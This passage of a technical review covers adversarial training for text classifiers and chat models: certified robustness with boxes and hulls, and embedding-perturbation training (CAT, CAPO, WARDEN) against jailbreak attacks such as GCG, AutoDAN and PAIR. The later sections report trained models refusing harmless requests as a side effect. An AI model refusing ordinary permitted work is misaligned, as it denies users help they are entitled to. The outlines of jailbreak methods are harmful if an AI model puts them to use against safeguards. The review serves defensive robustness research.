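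Most of FAT's advantage comes from longer training. On IMDB, going from 10 to 30 epochs added 33 points, while starting from the previous perturbation instead of random noise added 3.5. When PGD also ran for 30 epochs, it nearly matched FAT but took about three times as much computation. Accuracy on unaltered text levels off after a few epochs, but robustness keeps improving, so earlier comparisons that stopped at ten epochs probably underestimated every method that perturbs embeddings.

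Yang and colleagues also tried values of ε from 0.1 to 1.0. Accuracy under attack was best at 0.2, changed little up to 0.4, and then fell markedly. Accuracy on unaltered text fell with it, especially on QNLI. Both these results and the FreeLB++ result, in which a limit of 1 beat a limit of 0.1, are compatible with a best length of a few tenths for the whole text. The FreeLB++ perturbations did not reach the limit of 1, whereas a FAT step of 1.0 is that long.

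A perturbation of 0.23 is very small for a long text. The IMDB reviews in these experiments average 268 words, so it moves each word by about 0.014 if spread evenly, while the two closest embeddings in BERT-tiny are at least 0.03 apart. The training perturbations hardly ever turn one word into another, yet the model becomes much harder to fool by swapping words.

The protection extends to some attacks that have access to the model's internals. GBDA, which uses the model's gradients to search for adversarial texts, reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 0.4%, but the FAT model's only to 46.8%. Against MAYA, which can rephrase whole sentences as well as replace words, FAT raised accuracy only from 4.3% to 8.8%.

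## A separate region for each word: boxes and convex hulls

FreeLB and its successors use the same radius or step size for every text, however far its words are from their synonyms. The alternative is to list the substitutes an attacker could use for each word and build that word's permitted region from their embeddings. A word with distant substitutes then gets a large region, and a word with no substitutes cannot move.

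### One word with two substitutes

Suppose a word's embedding is at (0, 0) and its two substitutes are at (3, 0) and (0, 1). A ball centered on the word needs a radius of 3 to reach both, so its area is π × 3², or about 28.3. The smallest box that contains all three points and has sides parallel to the axes measures 3 by 1, so its area is 3. The convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the points, is a triangle with an area of 1.5.

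The ball is so large because the farthest substitute sets its radius in every direction. It even contains (−3, 0), which lies in the opposite direction from that substitute. Dong and colleagues made the same comparison with real word vectors, projected onto two dimensions. On average, the hull had 29.2% of the area of the smallest box and 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball.

### Steering perturbations towards real words

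The earliest designs kept a limit on length but restricted the direction. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* takes the ten nearest neighbours of each word and computes the unit vector dₖ that points from the word to each of them. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

δ = α₁d₁ + … + α₁₀d₁₀, with ‖α‖2 ≤ ε

Here α contains the weights for all the words in the text. The trainer finds the worst weights with one gradient step, as Miyato and colleagues did for the perturbation itself. The neighbour with the largest weight shows which word the perturbation points to. In one film review, the perturbation pushed "better" towards "worse". This change is easy to interpret, but a reader would label the altered review differently.

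In the two-dimensional example, this restriction still permits a ball, because the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights may be negative. With 256-dimensional embeddings, the method does confine each word's perturbation to the ten dimensions that its neighbours span. But it gives every direction a length of 1, which discards each neighbour's distance from the word.

The best radius was 15, compared with 5 for unrestricted perturbations. The error rate barely changed on IMDB, from 6.12% to 6.08%, but fell from 15.84% to 14.24% on Rotten Tomatoes. These error rates are for unaltered text, so they don't measure protection against an attacker.

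Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, allow each word to move towards only one neighbour. They compute an ordinary perturbation, find the neighbour whose direction is closest to that of the perturbation, and project the perturbation onto that neighbour's direction. In the example, a perturbation of (2, 0.5) would become (2, 0). They then keep the longest quarter of the perturbations and leave the other words unchanged.

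Their step size was 25, yet the perturbed embeddings still tended to be closer to the original word than to any other. The same was true of the two earlier methods. All three classified about 93.5% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, so the restrictions had little effect on this accuracy. None of these methods trains the model on a complete substitution.

### Boxes and interval bounds

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, wanted a guarantee that no permitted combination of substitutions could change a classifier's answer. Checking every combination is impossible, because the median IMDB review has 10³¹ of them. They therefore put a box around each word and its substitutes. If S is the set of these words and φ(w)ⱼ is entry j of the embedding of word w, the box allows entry j to take any value between

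lⱼ = min over w in S of φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max over w in S of φ(w)ⱼ

They do not search this box for its worst point. Instead, they use interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. For a neuron that computes a·x + b, the range is

a·c + b ± |a|·h

where c is the centre of the box, h contains half its width in each direction, and |a| contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that only rises, such as ReLU, can simply be applied to both ends of the range. If the final range leaves the correct label ahead of all others, the model has a certificate for that text.

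In the two-dimensional example, c and h are both (1.5, 0.5). A neuron that adds the two entries therefore gets a range of 2 ± 2, or 0 to 4. The real words give only 0, 3 and 1. The value of 4 comes from the corner (3, 1), where there is no word. If the classifier gives the right answer whenever the neuron stays below 3.5, no substitution can fool it, but the box's upper bound of 4 is too high to prove this. The box method can therefore fail to certify a robust model, although any certificate it does give is correct.

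To make certificates easier to obtain, Jia and colleagues include the upper bound in the training loss:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst loss

Training started with boxes of zero size and gradually enlarged them. Using full-size boxes from the beginning lowered certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points for a convolutional network.

The table shows their results on IMDB and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The genetic attack repeatedly alters and recombines texts to find one that fools the model. It can miss successful substitutions, so it overestimates robustness, while the certificates underestimate it.

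| Data and model | Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Boxes | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Boxes | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Boxes | 75.0% | 72.7% |

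For the convolutional network trained with boxes, the true figure must be between 74.2% and 75.0%. Training with boxes lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

The boxes worked only because training could reshape the embeddings. Jia and colleagues passed fixed GloVe vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the boxes. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development examples. Box training made the boxes narrower for 78.2% of the words that had substitutes. The size of a substitution therefore depends partly on training, which can move substitutes closer together.

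A box around every word also lets an attacker replace all the words at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit the attacker to k substitutions and argue that an input box would be far too loose for this. They start with the whole text's embedding x and the embeddings p₁, p₂, … of every version with one substitution. Their region is the convex hull of x and the points

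x + k(pₘ − x)

With k = 2, each displacement doubles. The midpoint of two of the resulting points is x + (p₁ − x) + (p₂ − x), the text with both substitutions made. The hull therefore contains every permitted text. Huang and colleagues run these corner points through the first layer and use boxes only after that layer.

They tested the method on SST, a set of one-sentence film reviews short enough for them to try every combination of up to three synonym substitutions. The share of reviews classified correctly under all combinations was 69.8% with ordinary training, 74.6% with adversarial training and 76.5% with interval-bound training. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 84.8%, 85.0% and 81.7%, respectively.

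Distances between synonyms also affected certification. When Huang and colleagues switched from GloVe to counter-fitted vectors, in which synonyms are closer together, the number of examples they could certify increased by up to 33.2%.

### How the gap between box and hull grows

In the two-dimensional example, the hull has half the area of the box. If a word has d substitutes, each displaced along a different axis, the hull has 1/d! of the box's volume. This fraction is 1/6 in three dimensions and about 1/3,600,000 in ten dimensions.

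Volume is no longer useful for real embeddings. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight substitutes per word and use 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. The convex hull of nine points, the word and eight substitutes, has at most eight dimensions, so its volume in the 300-dimensional space is zero.

A better measure is how much each region exaggerates the effect on a neuron. Suppose a word has one substitute, which differs from it by s in each of d entries, and the neuron's weights are all 1 or −1, with signs unrelated to the displacement. Most of the changes cancel out, so the substitution typically shifts the neuron by about s√d. In the box, the entries can move independently. About half of them can push the neuron up, so its upper bound rises by about sd/2. The exaggeration is

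(sd/2) / (s√d) = √d / 2

or about 8.7 for 300 dimensions. The hull is just the line between the two words, so it doesn't exaggerate at all. Each further layer can add its own exaggeration, which helps explain why Jia and colleagues could certify almost nothing for ordinarily trained networks.

### Convex hulls with sparse weights

Dong and colleagues use the hull for adversarial training. Every point in it is a weighted average of the embeddings v₁, …, v_T of the word and its substitutes:

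v̂ = w₁v₁ + … + w_T v_T, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_T = 1

Ordinary projected gradient descent would have to find the nearest point in the hull after every step, which is slow because the hull changes whenever training moves the embeddings. Dong and colleagues avoid this by computing the weights from unrestricted numbers ŵⱼ:

wⱼ = exp(ŵⱼ) / (exp(ŵ₁) + … + exp(ŵ_T))

These weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the attacker can change the ŵⱼ freely without leaving the hull. The attacker takes ten gradient steps on the ŵⱼ to find the perturbation.

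If the loss were linear, its maximum over the hull would be at a corner, which is a real word. The loss of a neural network is curved, so the maximum may be at a mixture of words. In the example, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the point (0.75, 0.25), which no attacker can produce by typing. Dong and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective that is proportional to the entropy of the weights:

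H(w) = −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + w_T ln w_T)

The entropy is 1.04 for the mixture above but only 0.20 for weights of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, which give (2.88, 0.02), almost exactly the substitute at (3, 0). With the penalty, a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB rose from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack and from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, which replaces the most influential words one by one. The model seems to gain more from perturbations that resemble real substitutions than from stronger ones that do not.

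Hull training also changes the embeddings more directly than ball training does. In a ball, the perturbation is a constant added to the original word's embedding, so the update moves only that embedding. In the hull, the perturbed point is a weighted average of the embeddings of all the substitutes, so the update moves each of them in proportion to its weight.

Much of the protection is in the embeddings. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from a hull-trained LSTM and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. It was 73.4% accurate under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with GloVe vectors. A convolutional network built on the same embeddings reached 71.9%.

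### Ball, box and hull under attack

Dong and colleagues compared all three regions, taking some of the box results from Jia and colleagues.

| Data and model | Region | Accuracy on unaltered text | Under the genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | None | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Ball | 84.5% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Box | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
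| IMDB, convolutional network | Hull | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | None | 80.1% | 28.8% | 15.4% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ball | 74.8% | 35.0% | 16.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Box | 79.4% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Hull | 77.2% | 76.3% | 75.1% |

Under attack, the hull is 1 to 7 points more accurate than the box, and both are far more accurate than the ball. For an LSTM on IMDB, the hull was also more accurate on unaltered reviews, at 82.5% against 76.8% for the box. But only the box comes with a guarantee. The hull's accuracy under attack was measured against two attacks, and a better attack could lower it.

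The large gap between the ball and the box or hull reflects differences in size and in knowledge of the attackers' substitutes, as well as shape. Dong and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 1 for each word, on normalized embeddings. If these have 300 entries, their typical length is √300, or about 17, so the largest radius is only 6% of an embedding's length. Most substitutes are probably well outside such a ball. The box and hull also used the attackers' list of substitutes, which the ball did not.

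The hull method can also be used to train BERT, because it needs only an embedding layer. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. Methods that perturb BERT's embeddings without a synonym list had no such loss.

### Certification from 2020 to 2026

Interval bounds get looser with every layer, so they suit shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried them on BERT and got no usable result. Researchers have since looked for tighter bounds or for ways to avoid bounding the network's layers.

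Xu and colleagues replace the constant limits on a model's output with linear functions of the embeddings. A linear function adds up a separate contribution from each word, so its worst case is easy to find exactly. For each word, they find the actual substitute that lowers the score most, then choose the combination of up to k substitutions that lowers it most overall. This last step does not use a box around the input.

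On SST-2, a version of SST with two labels, interval bounds certified 0.6% of the reviews against six substitutions for an ordinarily trained Transformer, the same type of network as BERT but much smaller. Linear bounds certified 38.7%, and 77.4% after the Transformer was trained for certification. Its accuracy on unaltered text was then 78.5%.

*SAFER* (2020) treats the network as a black box and averages its predictions over random synonym substitutions. It then calculates q, the most that any permitted attack can change this average. If the average probability is 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative", and q is 0.25, an attacker can at worst bring them to 0.55 and 0.45. The prediction is still "positive", so the text is certified. The method works for a model of any depth, but random substitutions also blur real differences in meaning. In the experiments of *Certified Robustness Against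 Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. That paper's own method had certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

*CluCERT* (2025) extends this kind of averaging to large language models. It removes less informative tokens, generates versions of the text by substituting synonyms, and uses clustering to discard versions whose meaning has changed.

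Other recent work limits how steeply a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a number Mⱼ for each input entry that the slope of the output F never exceeds. Any perturbation δ then satisfies

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ M₁|δ₁| + M₂|δ₂| + …

Training adds the sum of these numbers to the loss, which pushes the slopes down. Bouri and Saoud report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7% better than interval bounds. Their interval-bound baseline must have been below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reached with a convolutional network, so part of the gain may come from the choice of baseline.

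*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits the curvature, using numbers Tⱼₖ that bound the second derivatives. This adds ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ| to the right-hand side. *S-GBT* certifies 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% more than with slopes alone.

This improvement probably comes from training, where penalizing curvature may produce a smoother network with smaller slopes. The added term cannot itself be the reason. Mⱼ already limits the slope everywhere between the original and the altered text, so the formula is valid without the term, and including it weakens the guarantee by making the right-hand side larger. Both methods have formulas only for fairly simple architectures, such as LSTMs and convolutional networks, not for Transformers.

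### The attacker's synonym list

All these regions depend on a list of substitutes, and an attacker can use a different list. Bouri and Saoud call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's list. Their training penalty does not need a list, but their certificates cover only a fixed set of nearby words.

The problem is serious because common synonym sources hardly overlap. A looser region can cover more unlisted synonyms by chance, but this advantage disappears in 300 dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, a new synonym at (2, 0.8) would be inside the box but outside the triangle. For 300 dimensions, suppose that the entries of a new synonym and of the nine listed words are independent draws from the same distribution. Each entry of the new synonym then has an 80% chance of falling within the range of the other nine, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.8³⁰⁰, or about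 10⁻²⁹. Real synonyms are more alike than random draws, but a box will still rarely contain one that the defender did not list.

A defender can respond by training on a longer list of substitutes than the attacker is likely to use. Jia and colleagues trained on up to eight neighbours of each word, while the attacker in their tests could use only those that were plausible in the sentence according to a language model. This covers an attacker who uses only part of the defender's list, but not one who takes substitutes from a different thesaurus.

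Longer lists also make the regions larger and bring in words with other meanings. Jia and colleagues considered the extreme case of treating words as identical whenever a chain of neighbours connects them. This would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The list can also distort what the model learns. Since the attacker cannot replace words that have no listed substitutes, a model can raise its certified accuracy by basing its answers on those words. Jia and colleagues note that this is not a valid defence in general, so they deleted every word outside the counter-fitted vocabulary from the IMDB reviews.

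In the comparison of ball, box and hull, both attacks drew on the same substitutes as the defences. The figures for the box and the hull therefore probably overstate the protection against an attacker who uses a different thesaurus. A fairer test would use attacks with a list of substitutes that the defender has not seen.

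## Chat models: a radius set as a fraction of the average embedding

No list of word substitutes can cover the attacks on a chat model, because an attacker can add a meaningless string to a request, wrap it in a story or rewrite it completely. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues therefore returned to using a ball around each token's embedding, with a relative radius, and several later studies have adopted their method.

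### From keeping a label to refusing a request

An attack on a text classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, but an attack on a chat model must produce a harmful reply. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore use training examples with three parts: a harmful request, a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y. The requests come from HarmBench, a collection for testing chat models, and the safe reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that." To find the δ that makes ŷ most likely, they take ten steps, each moving every entry of δ by a fixed amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.

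If the radius is too large, the perturbed request may no longer be harmful, and training then teaches the model to refuse a request it should answer.

### CAT and CAPO

The first method, CAT, minimizes the sum of three terms:

−½ log p(y | X + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | X + δ) − log p(answer | ordinary request)

The first two terms train the model to favour the refusal over the harmful reply. The third trains it on ordinary conversations without perturbations, seven for each harmful example, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

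Suppose the refusal has a probability of 0.2 under the perturbation and the harmful reply 0.5. Before weighting, the first two terms are 1.61 and −0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.01, the terms fall to 0.51 and −4.61. The second term has no lower limit as the probability of the harmful reply approaches zero. In early experiments this term dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs, usually 0.5 for the first term and −5 for the second, below which further decreases hardly count.

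The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are p₀:

h = log [p(y | X + δ) / p₀(y | X)] − log [p(ŷ | X + δ) / p₀(ŷ | X)]

Training minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. If the refusal is three times as likely as the harmful reply under the original model, it should be 3 × e², or about 22, times as likely under the new model, even with the perturbation. Overshooting the target is penalized as much as falling short, which keeps the model close to the original. The frozen copy is given the request without the perturbation, because perturbing its input made training unstable.

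### The radius rule

If the average embedding has length L, each token's perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to εL. Xhonneux and colleagues give one value of ε per model in their main text, but their published training settings differ from those values for the two smallest models.

| Model | ε in the main text | ε in the training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.1 | 0.3 for CAT, 0.1 for CAPO |
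| Phi-3-mini | 0.1 | 0.3 for CAT, 0.05 for CAPO |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.075 | 0.075 for CAT |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 for CAT |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 for CAT |

Embedding lengths differ between models, so an absolute radius of 0.05 would be 10% of the average length in a model where that average is 0.5, but 2.5% where it is 2. Setting the radius as a fraction of the average length evens this out between models, but not between tokens within a model. If the average length is 1 and ε is 0.1, an embedding of length 0.5 can move by 20% of its own length and one of length 2 by 5%.

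When every token moves by the full radius, the whole perturbation is about ε times as long as the text's embedding matrix. At 5% to 10%, this ratio is close to the 6% for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph and well above the 2% for Miyato and colleagues' film reviews. Perturbations of this size are still far too small to turn one token into another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest other token is typically about 12 times as far away as a token can move with a radius of 0.1.

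The step size may limit the perturbation before the radius does. For Mistral-7B, the step size α is 0.0001 and each embedding has 4,096 entries, so one step is 0.0001 × √4,096 = 0.0064 long, and ten steps can cover at most 0.064. If the step size is absolute, the 5% radius therefore limits the perturbation only when the average embedding is shorter than 0.064/0.05 = 1.28.

### Attack success before and after training

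Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests with three automated attacks. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to the request, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and PAIR has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request. The table also includes R2D2, an earlier method that trains on real token strings instead of perturbed embeddings. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

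| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% |
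| Phi-3, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 56.7 | 5.51 | 97.5% |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% |

Training on small perturbations of embeddings thus gave substantial protection against text changes far outside the ball. GCG's success rate fell on every model, but CAT gave little protection against PAIR on Phi-3 and Mistral. CAPO reduced PAIR's success rate on Mistral to 7.5%, but the CAPO-trained Mistral answered only about two thirds of the harmless requests.

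With 40 requests, each one changes the measured failure rate by 2.5 percentage points. Phi-3 trained with CAPO resisted all 40 under all three attacks, but a model with a true failure rate of 7% would also resist all 40 about one time in twenty. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded against the same CAPO-trained model in 17.5% of cases.

MMLU scores fell by less than 4 points, while MT-Bench scores fell by up to 1.8 out of 10. The drops differ partly because the researchers ran MMLU without the chat template, the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's, so refusals that the training had tied to the chat format hardly showed up. When they ran 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, Zephyr refused none before adversarial training, 217 after CAT and 308 after R2D2.

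The wording of the training requests matters too. Most are commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that trained models tended to refuse commands, whether harmful or harmless, but to answer the same requests when they began with "Could you please". On politely worded harmful requests, CAT reduced Zephyr's compliance rate from 52.5% to 0%, while CAPO raised Gemma's from 5% to 10%.

### Training without perturbations, and with one step

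Nearly all of the protection against GCG in these experiments came from the perturbations rather than from practice at refusing. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this by training Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points, or one request, compared with 52.5 points when they included perturbations. On Phi-3, training without perturbations raised the rate by 2.5 points.

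For Gemma, a single step of length ε worked about as well as ten steps. It lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, 10 points more than ten steps did, but that difference is only four requests out of 40. It also lowered scores on MMLU and on a test of school science questions slightly more than ten steps did.

Even ten steps on the embeddings take far less computation than a search over tokens. Each of R2D2's five search steps takes one backward pass to shortlist changes and 513 forward passes to try them, so one training example takes 5 × (1 + 513) = 2,570 passes through the model. Ten steps on the embeddings take ten forward and ten backward passes, or 20. Over all of training, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000.

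### What a larger radius does

Xhonneux and colleagues also fine-tuned seven Gemma models with CAPO, using ε from 0.00125 to 0.3 and β from 0 to 0.5. They measured robustness by the "GCG loss", the loss on the harmful reply after a GCG attack, which is high if the reply stays unlikely. The resulting models ranged from a very robust one with no measurable knowledge to one that was slightly more capable than the original but easier to attack.

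In a separate comparison, Xhonneux and colleagues tested radii of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. The GCG loss ranged from near 0 to about 14.9, and the MMLU score from 0 to 0.39. In the main text, they conclude that a larger radius makes the model more robust and less useful. In the appendix, they describe the opposite trend for the same results, with the GCG loss falling and the MMLU score rising as the radius grows.

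The main text is more plausible. A radius of zero amounts to training without perturbations, which left Gemma's MMLU score almost unchanged and gave hardly any protection. If the appendix were right, a tiny radius would ruin the model and increasing the radius would repair it.

But the main text's account is itself hard to reconcile with the results table. It implies that the model with a radius of 0.1 scored 0 on MMLU, whereas the table's Gemma model, which also used CAPO and a radius of 0.1, scored 37.5. The two runs may have differed in β or another setting. The direction of the trade-off is therefore fairly safe to accept, but these figures do not show at what radius a chat model breaks down.

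### A correlation of 0.99 from four models

Training on perturbed embeddings is useful only if the resulting robustness carries over to real text. As evidence that it does, Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of r = 0.99 between a model's loss under an embedding attack and its GCG loss. If the two losses were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance with probability p = 0.0075.

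These two numbers reveal how many models the correlation rests on. The usual test converts r into

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of models, and compares t with a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For r = 0.99, the two-sided p-values are as follows.

| Number of models | p-value for r = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.00002 |

With four models, the formula simplifies to p = 1 − |r|. A p-value of 0.0075 then gives r = 0.9925, which rounds to the reported 0.99. No other number of models fits. The correlation therefore probably uses the four models from the comparison of radii, not all seven.

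With only four points, the 95% confidence interval for r is wide, from about 0.68 to nearly 1 by the standard approximation. One extreme point can also produce a high correlation. Suppose three models have GCG losses of 1, 2 and 3 and embedding-attack losses of 2, 1 and 2. The two sets of losses are uncorrelated, but adding a fourth model with losses of 15 and 12 raises the correlation to 0.99.

One such extreme model in the experiment, with a GCG loss of about 14.9, scored 0 on MMLU. Guessing among four options should score 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. A broken model assigns a low probability to almost any coherent reply, including a harmful one, so it appears robust to both kinds of attack.

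All four models are also versions of Gemma trained with the same method. The correlation is consistent with robustness carrying over from embeddings to text, but the lower attack success rates on five different models are much stronger evidence for this. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an embedding attack with no radius limit broke every model they tested it on, so the training does not make a model robust to arbitrarily large embedding perturbations.

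### The GPT-2 sweep from 0.05 to 0.10

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) gives clearer measurements of the radius, though on a small model that predicts ordinary text and was not trained to refuse requests. To find out whether robust models are easier to reverse-engineer, Elimadi trained copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens, varying only the relative radius and the weight of the loss on perturbed text.

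For each small batch, the absolute radius is

ε_abs = ε_rel × average of ‖E(xₜ)‖2 over the batch's ordinary tokens

where E(xₜ) is the embedding of token xₜ. If training lengthens the embeddings, the radius grows with them, which blocks the escape route that Miyato and colleagues closed by normalization. Each of the ten steps has a length of ε_abs/4, so together they can cover 2.5 times the radius, enough to cross the whole ball. The step size therefore cannot silently replace the radius as the real limit.

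The "year score" in the table comes from a task in which the model must complete a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. The score is the total probability the model assigns to correct years minus the total it assigns to incorrect ones.

| Relative radius | Weight of the perturbed loss | Rise in loss under attack | Year score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 0 | 1.642 | 0.671 |
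| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.584 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.554 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.559 |
| 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.442 |

At either weight, a larger radius makes the model more robust and lowers its year score, but the gains in robustness shrink quickly. At a weight of 0.5, going from no perturbations to a radius of 0.05 reduces the rise in loss by 1.148 and the year score by 0.112. Doubling the radius to 0.10 lowers the year score by about the same amount again, but reduces the rise in loss by only another 0.132.

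A larger weight can make up for a smaller radius. A radius of 0.05 with a weight of 0.5 gives almost the same results as a radius of 0.10 with a weight of 0.2, so a study that reports only the radius omits one of the two settings that determine the strength of training.

The choice of utility test also matters. On a second task, choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence, all seven models were 99.4% to 99.6% accurate, so this test alone would not have shown that the larger radius reduced utility.

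Elimadi also got worse results from one-step training than Xhonneux and colleagues did. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch with one-step perturbations had a loss of 1.20 under the attack used in training and 24.70 under ten-step PGD. One step may be safer for fine-tuning an already trained model than for training a new one, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Later tests of the same method

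Fu and Wang applied CAT to six chat models with a single radius of 0.05. They attacked each model with 100 harmful requests, five times per request. To measure usefulness, they had a language model compare the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, adjusting for length. The "win rate" is the share of comparisons the tested model won.

| Model | GCG success, original | GCG success, CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT |
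|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

The same radius reduced Qwen's win rate by 14 points and Mistral's by 75. Fu and Wang's formula does not scale the radius to embedding length. If they applied it as written, the radius was a different fraction of the embedding length in each model, which could explain some of the gap between the two losses. Both losses are much larger than the MMLU results of Xhonneux and colleagues would suggest, probably because win rates are based on whole answers in conversation.

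Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained several of the models with the public code. The results were most discouraging for Llama 2. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that CAT reduced GCG's success rate on this model from 42.5% to 5%, but Zhang and colleagues measured 32.5% both before and after training, and 30% on the released version of the trained model. For Mistral, they confirmed a large reduction, from 87.5% to 32.5%, though Xhonneux and colleagues had reported 17.5% after training. Each rate comes from only 40 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap for Llama 2. The protection depends on details of the training or the attack besides the radius.

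### WARDEN: the same radius, different weights

Zhang and colleagues propose WARDEN, which leaves the perturbations and their radius as they are and changes how much each training example counts. CAT and CAPO average the losses on all the perturbed examples in a batch. WARDEN replaces this average with

λε + (λ + κ) log [average of exp(L / (λ + κ))]

where L is the loss on one example, κ is a small constant and λ controls how strongly the training concentrates on the hardest examples. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)). With losses of 1 and 3 and λ + κ = 10, the harder example gets 55% of the weight. With λ + κ = 1, it gets 88%.

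The ε in this formula limits how far the weights can depart from equal weighting, measured by KL divergence. On Mistral with CAPO, the best ε was about 0.1, which looks like one of the relative radii above but does not measure the length of a perturbation.

The table gives the average success rate over plain harmful requests, human-written attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. The WARDEN results are for the version that recalculates the best λ at every training step.

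| Model and method | Attack success without WARDEN | With WARDEN | Harmless requests answered without WARDEN | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr, CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |

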